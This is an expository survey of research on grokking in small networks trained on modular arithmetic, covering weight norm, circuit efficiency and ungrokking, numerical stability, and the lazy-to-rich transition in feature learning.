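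In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau explain why regularisation other than weight decay can work. They trained a network on addition modulo 97, replacing weight decay with a penalty on the L1 norm (the sum of the weights' absolute values). The network still grokked, while its ordinary (L2) weight norm rose.

The two penalties can favour different solutions. Suppose the true values of two unknowns are a = 0 and b = 2, and the only training example is a + 2b = 4. The solution with the smallest ordinary norm is a = 0.8 and b = 1.6, which fits the example but is wrong. The L1 penalty favours solutions with many zeros, so the solution with the smallest L1 norm is the correct one, a = 0 and b = 2.

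Notsawo and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. They tried to recover a list of 100 numbers, only five of them non-zero, from 30 measurements. With an L1 penalty, the training error fell quickly and the error in the recovered list fell much later. With weight decay alone and large starting values, the error changed abruptly but they never recovered the correct list. So a falling norm can cause a sudden change in error without producing generalisation.

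They also prove that, under certain conditions, training has two phases. The network first fits the data close to its starting point. The penalty then moves it towards a solution with the preferred property, which takes a time proportional to

1 / (learning rate × penalty strength).

For weight decay, this matches the result of Liu and colleagues. In the more general version, a weak pressure slowly moves the network from one solution that fits the data to another, and the ordinary weight norm tracks that movement only if the pressure acts on the norm.

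### When rounding errors stop learning

Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without regularisation, which is puzzling if weight decay isn't necessary. Prieto and colleagues offer a numerical explanation in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025). Once a network has fitted its training data, it can keep lowering its loss by making all its outputs larger, without changing its answers. Eventually the outputs become so large that rounding errors disrupt the calculation of the loss, and learning stops.

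In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a computer rounds 1 + 0.00000004 to 1. If the right answer's score exceeds that of a single competitor by 17, the competitor's contribution to the calculation is about 0.00000004, so rounding removes it and the computed loss for that example is exactly zero.

Prieto and colleagues changed the loss calculation to avoid this problem, and their networks then grokked without regularisation. They also removed the part of each gradient that scales up the weights without changing their direction, which made networks generalise quickly. On this account, weight decay helps partly because it keeps the outputs small enough for learning to continue. Growth in the norm is then a sign that training is increasing the network's confidence without improving its answers, and it may also cause learning to stop.

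### Could the norm set the timing and competition the features?

The clamp and the hybrids suggest that features compete within the direction of the weights, which determines what the network learns, while the norm determines how long the competition takes. Truong and colleagues consider this possible, and they observed that representations concentrated on a few frequencies while the norm was falling. But they didn't intervene on the frequencies, so they can't say whether the falling norm caused the concentration.

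The division can't be complete, because features also affect timing and weight decay also affects what a network learns. Ding and colleagues' network improved sooner when restarted with only its two strongest frequencies, and weight decay limits how many frequencies remain.

A better test would compare the winning frequencies at different clamped norms. If the norm affects only the speed, the same starting weights and training data should lead to the same frequencies whether the network generalises after 1,500 steps or 28,000. Different frequencies would mean that the norm also affects which ones win. Truong and colleagues gave all their clamped runs matching seeds and saved the number representations at intervals, so they could check this without training new networks.

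## Does an efficient solution displace a memorising one?

An efficient solution probably does displace a memorising one, at least in networks that train with weight decay on enough examples. The most striking evidence is a reversal of grokking, in which a network that could add lost the ability when researchers removed most of its training examples. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) predicted this reversal from a theory in which a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit exist side by side.

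The memorising and generalising circuits both answer the training examples correctly. The generalising circuit takes longer to learn, but it needs less weight norm to produce the same output. Once it has formed, training can lower the weight-decay penalty by strengthening it and weakening the memorising circuit. The network's answers on the training examples stay the same, while its test accuracy rises.

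### Two circuits, one budget

Once a network has fitted its training data, increasing its weights can still reduce the training loss, but weight decay pushes the weights to shrink. One circuit is more efficient than another if it produces the same scores with a smaller weight norm.

Suppose that at strength 1, each circuit adds 1 to the score of the right answer on every training example. The generalising circuit has a norm of 1 at this strength and the memorising circuit a norm of 2. In a ReLU network with κ layers and no constant terms, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ. A circuit of strength w therefore has w^(1/κ) times its original norm. Weight decay penalises the squared norm, so the total cost is

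w_gen^(2/κ) × 1² + w_mem^(2/κ) × 2².

The following table divides a total strength of 9 between the circuits in four ways. Varma and colleagues used κ = 1.2 in their own simulation.

| Generalising strength | Memorising strength | Cost, κ = 1.2 | Cost, κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 155.8 | 17.3 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 61.3 | 13.6 |
| 8 | 1 | 36.0 | 8.0 |
| 9 | 0 | 38.9 | 4.3 |

All four rows have the same training loss. But the memorising circuit supports a wrong answer on an unseen pair, so the network in the first row gets that pair wrong, while those in the last two get it right. With κ = 1.2, the weight-decay penalty is lowest when the split is 8 to 1 in favour of the more efficient circuit, so the memorising circuit remains but is weaker. Varma and colleagues prove that when κ is 2 or more, the penalty is lowest when only the most efficient circuit is used.

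To add the delay, they simulated two circuits with fixed answers and adjustable strengths. Each strength was the product of two numbers. One number started at zero in both circuits, while the other started at 1 in the memorising circuit and 0.005 in the generalising one. Since each number grows at a rate proportional to the other, the generalising circuit began growing 200 times more slowly. Its growth became noticeable only at about step 2,500, and it then replaced the memorising circuit. When they gave the generalising circuit a norm of 4 instead of 1, it never grew. When they gave both circuits the same starting values, the delay vanished.

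These ingredients are enough to produce grokking, although the simulation can't show that real networks work this way. In the simulation, the circuit that eventually wins starts out worse, which is the opposite of what a lottery-ticket explanation would predict.

### Why memorising gets more expensive

When a new pair of numbers is added to the training set, a memorising circuit almost certainly gets the sum wrong and needs more weight norm to store the answer. A circuit that can add already gives the right answer, so it needn't change.

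With only a handful of examples, storing the answers is more efficient than learning to add. As the training set grows, the two circuits should become equally efficient at some point, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size. The network should grok when the training set is well above this size and keep memorising permanently when it is well below. Changing the strength of weight decay shouldn't move this point, because it scales the penalty on both circuits by the same factor, but it can change how long the transition takes.

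To measure efficiency, Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 with many seeds, training-set sizes and strengths of weight decay. They trained some on completely random labels, so those networks could only memorise. They gave others large training sets and checked that over 95% of these networks' output consisted of the waves that carry out addition. To reach a given score, the memorising networks needed a larger norm when they had more examples to fit, but the generalising networks did not.

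The random labels probably make memorising look less efficient than it is for real sums, because a network can store 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as one fact only if they have the same answer. Results also varied a lot between seeds, and at the extremes some memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones.

### Taking examples away

If the theory is right, shrinking the training set below the critical size should make a network that has grokked go back to memorising. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs, then continued training them on subsets of seven sizes, from 390 to 1,494 pairs, with ten seeds for each size.

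The networks already answered every example in these subsets correctly, but with the smaller subsets, test accuracy dropped from 100% to almost zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. With intermediate subsets, test accuracy settled between those values. The drop occurred at the same subset size whatever the strength of weight decay, as predicted. On nine other tasks, test accuracy also often fell to nearly zero, and for most of them the subset size at which it fell did not depend on weight decay.

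This evidence is impressive because the researchers only removed training examples. Neural networks often forget old skills when they train on new material, but this network was given no new material, and nothing in the remaining data contradicted what it had learned.

### Partial generalisation

Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient. The theory allows either one circuit to dominate or a mixture of both, depending on how the weight penalty grows as a circuit strengthens. A mixture would produce "semi-grokking", a late rise to middling test accuracy.

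Varma and colleagues looked for semi-grokking in 200 runs, ten at each of 20 training-set sizes from 1,500 to 2,050 pairs. At least six ended in clear semi-grokking. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. One run with 1,532 pairs reached about 55% test accuracy after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, then rose to 100% as its weight norm suddenly dropped. Varma and colleagues suggest that training had found a more efficient generalising circuit.

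Semi-grokking exists, but the theory did not strictly require it, and six runs out of 200 is weak support for a stable mixture. The experiments also show no single critical size. One network that started from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 pairs, while networks that had already learned to add kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues concede that the idea of a critical size is oversimplified, because the initial weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

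### How this differs from a lottery

Like the lottery-ticket explanation, the efficiency theory has a generalising part that grows, but it doesn't require that part to be small. Replacing a ReLU neuron with 100 copies whose incoming and outgoing weights are all a tenth as large changes neither the network's output nor its weight norm. Weight decay therefore penalises one strong neuron and 100 weak ones equally. This fits Sager and colleagues' finding that a network can spread its circuit over nearly every neuron and still grok at almost the same weight norm.

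A generalising circuit can start with no advantage, stay weaker than the memorising circuit for thousands of steps, and still displace it, as long as it eventually forms and weight decay continues.

The two explanations differ on ungrokking, in which a network that has generalised returns to memorising after researchers remove training examples. The generalising circuit is already fully grown when the examples are removed, so good starting weights and continued growth alone give no reason for memorisation to replace it. The efficiency theory predicts this reversal, and also predicts that the strength of weight decay won't change the dataset size at which it happens. One could add efficiency to the lottery-ticket explanation to cover ungrokking, but the efficiency part would then explain the result.

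Chance at initialisation could still determine which generalising circuit forms. Varma and colleagues note that networks typically add using the frequencies that were strongest at initialisation, and they suspect that some sets of frequencies are more efficient than others. That would fit the partial predictability that Ding and colleagues found. The efficiency theory also doesn't explain why the generalising circuit takes longer to learn, which Varma and colleagues list as an open question.

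In one run that Varma and colleagues picked at random, training accuracy was perfect by step 200. Until step 1,500, the outputs of both the memorising and generalising circuits grew while the total norm fell, so displacement is not a simple transfer of weight from one circuit to the other. The generalising output had overtaken the memorising one by then, but test loss began to fall only at step 3,500. Their method tends to overestimate the generalising part, so the real crossover may have come later. Nanda and colleagues measured a gradual rise in excluded loss, which also suggests that displacement starts well before test accuracy jumps.

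Weight decay can produce delayed generalisation without two separate circuits. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) describes a model that predicts w₁a + w₂b and has a single training example, 1 + 1 = 2. The weights start at −1 and 1. Training quickly brings them close to 0 and 2, which fits the example but gives 10 for 3 + 5. Weight decay then moves them slowly towards 1 and 1, the smallest weights that fit, and the model can add. The model has no competing subnetworks to select from. Weight decay leads to generalisation here because addition is the low-norm solution. The solution that generalises isn't the low-norm one in every task, as the sparse-recovery experiments in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* showed.

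### Larger networks need fewer examples

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, extended the theory to networks of different sizes. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, with 11 seeds per setting. A network of width 64 needed about 3,000 training pairs to generalise almost perfectly, while one of width 32 needed about 4,000. Wider networks could also memorise more random labels. The combination of width and training-set size led to four kinds of behaviour:

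| Width | Training pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3,000 | Memorised some pairs, then improved on training and test pairs together |
| 32 | 2,600 | Memorised every training pair and didn't generalise |
| 32 | 3,000 | Memorised every training pair, then generalised partly |
| 64 | 3,000 | Grokked |

The smallest network couldn't store the whole training set, so it could reduce its training loss by learning the rule. Its weight norm rose as it generalised. In the network that grokked, the norm fell, as one would expect if a more efficient circuit was replacing the memorising one.

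This account explains why a larger network can do worse than a smaller one. With 2,600 training pairs, test accuracy first improved with width, then fell to zero at widths of 24 to 40, and improved again at larger widths. It fell because networks of 24 to 40 could memorise all the pairs, and memorising was still more efficient than adding. Huang and colleagues correctly predicted that a harder rule would make this drop larger. With 3,000 pairs, accuracy fell to zero at width 24 when the task was (a + b)² instead of a + b.

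Huang and colleagues also mixed the addition task with random answers to subtraction questions, which a network can only memorise. Networks then had to be about 1,570 times larger to learn addition. Huang and colleagues think that a network needs spare capacity after storing the random answers. If so, more random answers should require a larger network, but doubling their number from 3,000 to 6,000 made little difference to the size needed.

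The benefit of width is consistent with both the efficiency explanation and the lottery-ticket explanation. A wider network may find a more efficient way to add, or it may contain more neurons with good starting weights, as in Edelman and colleagues' work on sparse parity.

### Is memorisation cheaper or just faster?

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that small networks often generalised with no delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorise their whole training set. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of all division problems modulo p, for ten primes between 97 and 139. Their result contradicts Huang and colleagues' assumption that a network with enough capacity will memorise its training set first.

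Song and Ye propose that the delay appears when memorising becomes faster than generalising. They estimated memorising speed by training the same networks on random labels. Their fitted formula gives about 3,100 epochs for networks that need half their capacity to memorise the data, and 37 for those that need a tenth. Large networks therefore memorise quickly and have to replace the memorising solution later.

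Over the ten primes, the network size at which the two speeds matched correlated strongly with the size at which consistent delays began (rank correlation 0.988), but the delays began in networks about 32% smaller than predicted. Song and Ye extrapolated their formulas to larger primes and predicted that no network size would consistently grok for primes above about 168. They found five exceptions at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199.

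Differences in learning speed can explain why a network memorises first, but not why a more efficient solution would later replace the memorising one. Without some pressure to change, the memorising solution could stay in place forever.

The number of examples also matters less than how much each solution has to store. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) studies networks that combine stored facts to infer new ones. A memorising circuit stores both the basic facts and the inferred ones. In these experiments, a higher ratio of inferred to basic facts sped up grokking, while a larger dataset with the same ratio didn't. This fits the efficiency theory, because adding both kinds of fact in the same ratio means both circuits have to store more.

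### What if there is no weight decay?

In this theory, weight decay causes the displacement, and it usually matters in practice. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs at each of eight weight decay strengths, on arithmetic modulo 97. No network grokked at strengths of 0.001 or 0.01. All did at strengths from 0.1 to 1, and the average time to generalise fell from 12,700 steps to 2,100 as weight decay increased over that range. At 2, only three networks grokked, and at 5 none did. The networks that failed at low strengths may just have needed more steps, since generalising at 0.01 would take about 127,000 steps if the time is inversely proportional to weight decay.

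Sager and colleagues found that every network trained with a nonzero weight decay of up to 0.003 grokked, and none trained without weight decay grokked within 15,000 epochs. They also measured the part of the weight norm that has almost no effect on the training answers. This part ended up smaller in every kind of network that grokked than in any that only memorised, although no single threshold early in training predicted the outcome. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, found that the total norm at grokking was typically 42% of its value at memorisation. Displacement would produce such a fall, but so would weight decay acting on almost any solution whose weights are larger than it needs.

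Networks can grok without weight decay, and even while their weight norm rises. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suspect that gradient descent itself favours efficient circuits, as weight decay does, and later work gives some support for this.

Prieto and colleagues modified the gradients to stop training from simply scaling up the weights. With this change, a transformer reached 100% test accuracy on subtraction modulo 113 within 400 steps, without weight decay and without memorising first. Each step is at right angles to the weight vector, so it barely changes the vector's length, or norm. A step 1% as long as the vector increases the norm by only 0.005%. With the norm almost fixed, the network can lower its training loss only by giving the right answers a larger lead at the same norm, which is close to what efficiency means. So the result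 contradicts the claim that weight decay is necessary, but efficient circuits may still have an advantage.

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) argues instead that weight decay helps a network to generalise because smaller weights make each training step relatively larger. Networks whose weights were repeatedly rescaled to their original norm generalised quickly and consistently, while networks without this rescaling needed strong weight decay to do the same. This is a credible alternative, but it doesn't explain why removing training examples reverses grokking.

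*When Data Falls Short* claims to have gone below the critical dataset size, where memorising is more efficient than generalising. Its transformers learned to add modulo 107 from 20% of the pairs by imitating the output probabilities of a network that had already grokked addition modulo 113. Without this help, they hadn't generalised after 30,000 steps. But 20% is about 2,290 pairs, more than in any of the semi-grokking runs of Varma and colleagues, some of which needed millions of epochs. The dataset may therefore have been above the critical size, and the networks without help may just have needed more steps.

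Efficiency has a harder time explaining a late collapse in test accuracy. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks trained without weight decay that grokked and then, after much more training on the same examples, lost their ability to generalise. The critical dataset size can't explain this, because the training set never shrank. With a small amount of weight decay, test accuracy stayed at its peak. Any built-in bias of gradient descent towards efficient circuits is evidently not always strong enough to keep one in place.

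## Does the delay come from a late start of feature learning?

In some networks, the delay does come from a late start of feature learning. A network can fit its training data by combining random hidden features in the right proportions, and generalise only once those features change. Researchers have lengthened and removed the delay by controlling how soon the features change, sometimes without weight decay. But other networks develop useful features while they are still memorising, so a late start can't explain every case of grokking.

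This explanation could be right about when features change, and the lottery-ticket explanation could also be right about which features the network ends up using. However, the two differ on what happens during memorisation.

### Lazy and rich training

In the lazy regime, a network's weights change so little during training that its hidden neurons respond to each input almost as they did at the start. In the rich regime, the weights change enough that the neurons come to respond to different patterns in the input. This change in what the neurons respond to is called feature learning.

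A lazy network's output for an input x is approximately

f(w₀, x) + g(x) · (w − w₀),

where w₀ stands for the starting weights and w for the current ones. The list g(x) gives how strongly each weight affected the output for x at the start of training.

Such a network works by similarity. It treats two inputs x and x′ as similar if the same weights affect both, as measured by the kernel

K(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′).

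In the lazy regime, where a network doesn't learn features, its prediction for a new input is its initial output for that input plus a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the training examples. Training adjusts the coefficients in this sum but can't change which inputs count as similar.

Multiplying a network's output by a large number α makes it lazier, because tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the data. For example, a network might have a single weight w that starts at 1, and output α(w² − 1). The weight has to reach √(1 + 1/α) to raise the output from 0 to 1. With α = 1, the weight has to reach 1.41, which makes the output 41% more sensitive to the weight. With α = 100, it only has to reach 1.005, and the sensitivity rises by 0.5%. Large starting weights and very wide layers also make a network lazier.

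### Grokking without weight decay

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues produced grokking with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. Their main task was to learn the function ½(β·x)², where x is a list of D random numbers and β is a hidden direction. A fixed kernel needs on the order of D² examples to learn this function, while a network that learns features needs on the order of D. For D = 100, that is roughly 10,000 examples versus 100. Kumar and colleagues predicted that grokking would occur with training sets between these two sizes if feature learning started late.

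Their network has N neurons and computes

(α/N) × the sum over neurons of [h + (ε/2)h²],

where h is a neuron's weighted input. The network first tries to fit the examples with the linear part, h, which can't represent the target. Training loss falls while test loss rises. After 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, the neurons' weights turn towards β, and test loss falls.

With a small output scale α, training and test loss fell together. A larger α lengthened the delay between the two, and at very large values the network stayed close to its starting kernel and ended with a poor test loss. Kumar and colleagues divided the learning rate by α², so that the outputs initially changed at the same speed in every run.

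Changing α doesn't alter the starting weights, so any ticket they contain is the same in every run. Yet the delay ranged from none to very long. Its length in this experiment therefore can't be due to luck in the starting weights.

The number ε controls how well the starting features suit the task. With a smaller ε, the delay was longer but the final test loss was lower, because the network had to learn better features. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues mixed a small amount of the known solution into the starting weights, and the early rise in test loss disappeared. A large enough head start can evidently prevent this kind of grokking, although random weights would not normally provide one.

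Adjusting α also removed the delay on handwritten digits and nearly removed it in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. In the transformer, raising weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and raising α from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back. Kumar and colleagues suggest that weight decay helps by pushing a network out of the lazy regime.

Liu and colleagues induced grokking by starting with large weights. In the polynomial task, multiplying the starting weights by σ had about the same effect on feature learning as multiplying the output by σ². Large weights may therefore delay generalisation because they put the network in the lazy regime, rather than because it can generalise only at a smaller norm.

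Kumar and colleagues support this with runs on the polynomial task and on addition modulo 23, in which the norm rose throughout. The addition network trained on 90% of the pairs, which left only about 53 for testing. They also count these runs against the efficiency theory, because the generalising solution had a larger norm than the starting weights. But that theory compares the norms two circuits need to produce the same output, and the starting weights don't yet fit the data.

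Kumar and colleagues report in an appendix that the transformer's loss soon stopped matching that of its linearised version, yet the network later grokked. They conclude that a lazy start is sufficient for grokking but not necessary.

### Why a lazy network can't learn to add

Lazy networks are particularly ill-suited to modular addition. Before training, the numbers are interchangeable symbols, so the kernel, averaged over random starting weights, depends only on whether two pairs share their first number, second number, both or neither. The pair (3, 5) is as similar to (4, 4), which has the same sum, as to (4, 7), which doesn't.

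In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi and colleagues proved that a kernel method that treats the numbers as interchangeable must be trained on at least a fixed share of all p² pairs to generalise, however large p is. With less data, its expected squared error is at least half that of a network that always outputs zero. They also proved that the starting kernel of a wide enough network can fit the training data perfectly, so a lazy network can memorise the training pairs without learning to add.

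For the rich regime, they studied networks of squaring neurons that fit the training data with a large margin while keeping their largest weight small. These networks generalise from a number of pairs roughly proportional to p^(5/3), so the share of the table they need falls by about half when p is eight times larger.

The first proof doesn't give the size of the fixed share, so we can't tell from it whether 30 or 40% of the pairs, as in many grokking experiments, is too little for a kernel. The proof is also about squared error, but a network can have a large squared error and still rank the right answer first.

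Mohamadi and colleagues measured feature learning more directly by tracking the kernel of two-layer networks during training. The kernel barely changed before the networks had fitted their training data and changed drastically afterwards. With smaller starting weights, the networks had to change substantially before they could fit the data. The delay shrank and eventually disappeared, but training was slower.

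### Why the switch can be sudden

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) proves that a network can stay lazy for a long time and then change quickly. The proof covers smooth networks in which multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. The starting weights are a large multiple s of some standard size, and the weight decay λ is small.

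At first, weight decay shrinks the weights but hardly changes their direction. After time t, they are approximately

s · e^(−λt) × (the standard starting weights).

While the weights remain large, a tiny change of direction is enough to fit the data, so the network keeps behaving like a fixed kernel. This lasts until about

ln(s) / λ,

when the weights have shrunk to their standard size. Shortly afterwards, the network reaches a solution that satisfies the basic conditions for the largest margin at a given weight norm. For large enough s, the switch falls within any chosen percentage of this time, however small. The wait depends on norm and decay in the same way as in Liu and colleagues' formula, but the proof also explains what large weights do to learning.

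The proof covers two-class classification and squared-error tasks, but not the ReLU network that Lyu and colleagues trained on addition modulo 97. That network fitted its training data within a million steps and generalised within about ten million. At their settings, weight decay alone would take five million steps to shrink a weight by a factor of 2.7. Larger starting weights and weaker decay delayed the jump in generalisation, which is consistent with the theory. Without weight decay, the network still eventually generalised perfectly, but it did so gradually.

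Lyu and colleagues trained a model on 5% of the entries in a 97 × 97 multiplication table. Their theory predicts that a lazy network fills in the missing entries with zeros, except where it can copy a × b from b × a. The model fitted the known entries in about ten steps, but its error on the others dropped sharply only after about a million steps.

In another example, a model also grokked when trained on 256 examples, each with 100,000 entries of +1 or −1, only three of which mattered. In the analysis of this model, every weight starts at the same value, so none has a head start. A long delay followed by a sudden jump therefore does not require a lottery among the starting weights.

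Leaving the lazy regime doesn't guarantee better generalisation, either. Lyu and colleagues built a task on which the lazy solution generalises well but the later one doesn't. Test accuracy reached 100%, then fell to nearly 50%, which they call "misgrokking".

### How neurons choose their features

In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, Tian (2025) examines in more detail what happens once features begin to change. His theory divides the training of a network with one hidden layer into three stages.

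In the first stage, called lazy learning, the output layer fits the training data using the hidden neurons' random responses. Weight decay keeps this fit slightly imperfect, and the remaining error sends a signal about the correct answers back to the hidden layer. When weight decay is weak, the signal is proportional to the strength of the decay, so reducing the decay tenfold makes feature learning roughly ten times slower.

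In the second stage, each hidden neuron learns independently, and its weights change to increase a quantity that Tian calls energy. Tian calculates this by subtracting the neuron's average output from its output on each example, adding up the results separately for each correct answer, and halving the sum of the squared totals. The energy is zero if the neuron responds equally to every answer and higher if it distinguishes between them.

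Tian proves that for addition with an odd modulus and neurons that square their input, every local maximum of the energy is a single frequency. All these maxima are equally high. We can picture each neuron climbing to the nearest maximum, so the direction of its starting weights determines which frequency it learns.

This closely resembles the theory of He and colleagues, in which the frequencies inside a neuron compete without influence from other neurons. The two theories differ mainly in when the competition begins. In He and colleagues' theory, the network trains on every pair, so it has nothing to memorise and the frequencies compete from the first step. If the network has larger starting weights, the output layer in Tian's theory fits the training data before the competition begins.

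A wide layer can cover all the frequencies even if each neuron's frequency is set independently. If each neuron is assigned one of 11 frequencies at random, it takes about 33 neurons on average to cover all 11. That fits He and colleagues' network, whose 512 neurons covered all 11.

In the third stage, the neurons begin to interact, and those with similar responses push each other apart. If the network has learned only some frequencies, the energy changes so that its maxima lie only at the missing ones. This explains how a network learns the missing frequencies, but not why Nanda and colleagues' transformer stopped at five of its 56.

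Tian tested parts of the theory by training a network with 2,048 neurons on 40% of the pairs in addition modulo 71. The network grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without weight decay. The output weights changed most at first, then the hidden weights did. The conditions for neurons to learn independently held to within 8% throughout training, so interaction between neurons may have mattered little in this run.

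He also set the output weights to zero at the start, which removes the random part of the early signal to the hidden layer. Features then developed sooner, up to ten times sooner in some deeper networks. This supports the idea that a poor early signal delays feature learning. It also shows that features can develop before a network has memorised its training data, although Tian writes that memorisation has to come first.

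With little data, the outcome depends on the learning rate as well as the starting weights. On addition modulo 127, networks trained on 20% of the pairs learned waves at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002. At 0.005, they moved to higher-energy features that memorise the training pairs.

The theory doesn't predict how long each stage lasts, so it can't yet forecast the delay. It is also hard to reconcile with earlier work on output scale. Tian cites Kumar and colleagues as finding that a larger output scale speeds up grokking, but they reported the opposite. His analysis doesn't include their learning-rate adjustment, which may explain part of the disagreement.

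### The same features with and without a delay

If the delay depended on the kind of features a network learned, networks that generalise promptly should learn different features from those that grok. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe and colleagues compared the two kinds of network on addition modulo 113. They kept the architecture, share of training data and weight decay the same, and varied a single factor that multiplied all the starting weights. Networks grokked when the factor was above about 0.4 and learned steadily when it was below.

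Both groups of networks learned waves, with each neuron responding mainly to one frequency. The mean inverse participation ratio (IPR) was 0.43 in the networks that grokked and 0.53 in those that learned steadily. Manning-Coe and colleagues expect a value of about 0.5 when a neuron uses the sine and cosine of a single frequency, so these figures aren't directly comparable with He and colleagues' IPRs.

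The network learned wave features rather than other kinds whether or not generalisation was delayed, so the kind of feature it learned can't explain the delay. Rescaling the starting weights was also enough to create or remove the delay, even though it doesn't change any frequency's relative lead. An explanation of the delay has to account for why the same features sometimes took longer to form or to control the output.

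The IPR doesn't identify which frequencies won, so the comparison doesn't show that they were the same in both groups. Some sets of frequencies might still take longer to win than others.

The changes inside the network during the plateau in test accuracy also differed between tasks. In modular addition, the IPR rose throughout the plateau, so the features were already changing. Manning-Coe and colleagues also trained a network to recognise ordered and disordered states of the Ising magnet, where the useful feature is the magnet's energy. The neurons' correlation with this energy hardly changed during the plateau, while weight decay pulled the weights almost straight towards zero. The magnet task therefore fits a late start of feature learning better than modular addition does.

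### Useful features that the output ignores

Even when features develop late, the network may not use them at once. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, measured this lag on addition modulo 31. (This is Akash Kumar, not the Tanishq Kumar of 2023.) Repeatedly during training, they fitted a new output layer to the hidden neurons' responses, using only the training pairs and leaving the network itself unchanged. If the new layer gives correct answers on unseen pairs while the network still gets them wrong, the features are already good enough and the errors come from the network's own output layer.

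In 20 runs, training accuracy stayed at 100% from step 4,500 to step 12,000, a period fixed in advance, and the training loss varied by less than 8%. Over the same period, test accuracy rose from zero to above 90%, but with a refitted output layer it reached 90% more than 3,000 steps earlier. The share of the neurons' variation that depended only on the sum a + b rose from about 0.02 to 0.12.

The features changed after the network had fitted its training data, as we would expect if feature learning started late, but part of the remaining delay came from the output layer. The training method may exaggerate the effect. Apart from weight decay, each step had the same length even when the gradient was small, so the weights kept moving while the loss was flat. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also cite work in which networks generalise late with features that never change, and linear regression can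 grok without any hidden features.

### Does selection begin during memorisation?

The lazy-to-rich account and the ticket explanation can describe parts of one process. On this view, the network first memorises with random features. Once these features start to change, the network enters the rich regime, where tickets compete as different frequencies inside each neuron. The starting weights influence which frequency wins, and output scale, starting norm and weight decay affect when the competition begins.

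If training starts lazily, with the hidden weights barely moving during memorisation, a frequency that was ahead at initialisation is still ahead when the network has fitted its data. A measurement at step zero could therefore help predict which frequency will win, even though training hasn't yet selected or amplified any of them.

The conflict is over whether selection is already under way during memorisation. A lazy network can't be strengthening a ticket in its hidden layer while it memorises. Selection seems not to have begun at that stage in Mohamadi and colleagues' networks, because their kernel was nearly constant, but each neuron in He and colleagues' network already had a dominant frequency when memorisation ended.

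The first group of networks may have been in a lazier training regime. One could test this by training the same network from the same starting weights at several output scales, and recording the strongest frequency in each neuron at the start, when the network fits its training data, and after it generalises. If lazier training only delays feature learning, the frequencies that end up strongest should be largely the same at every scale, but at large scales they should become dominant only after the network has fitted its data.
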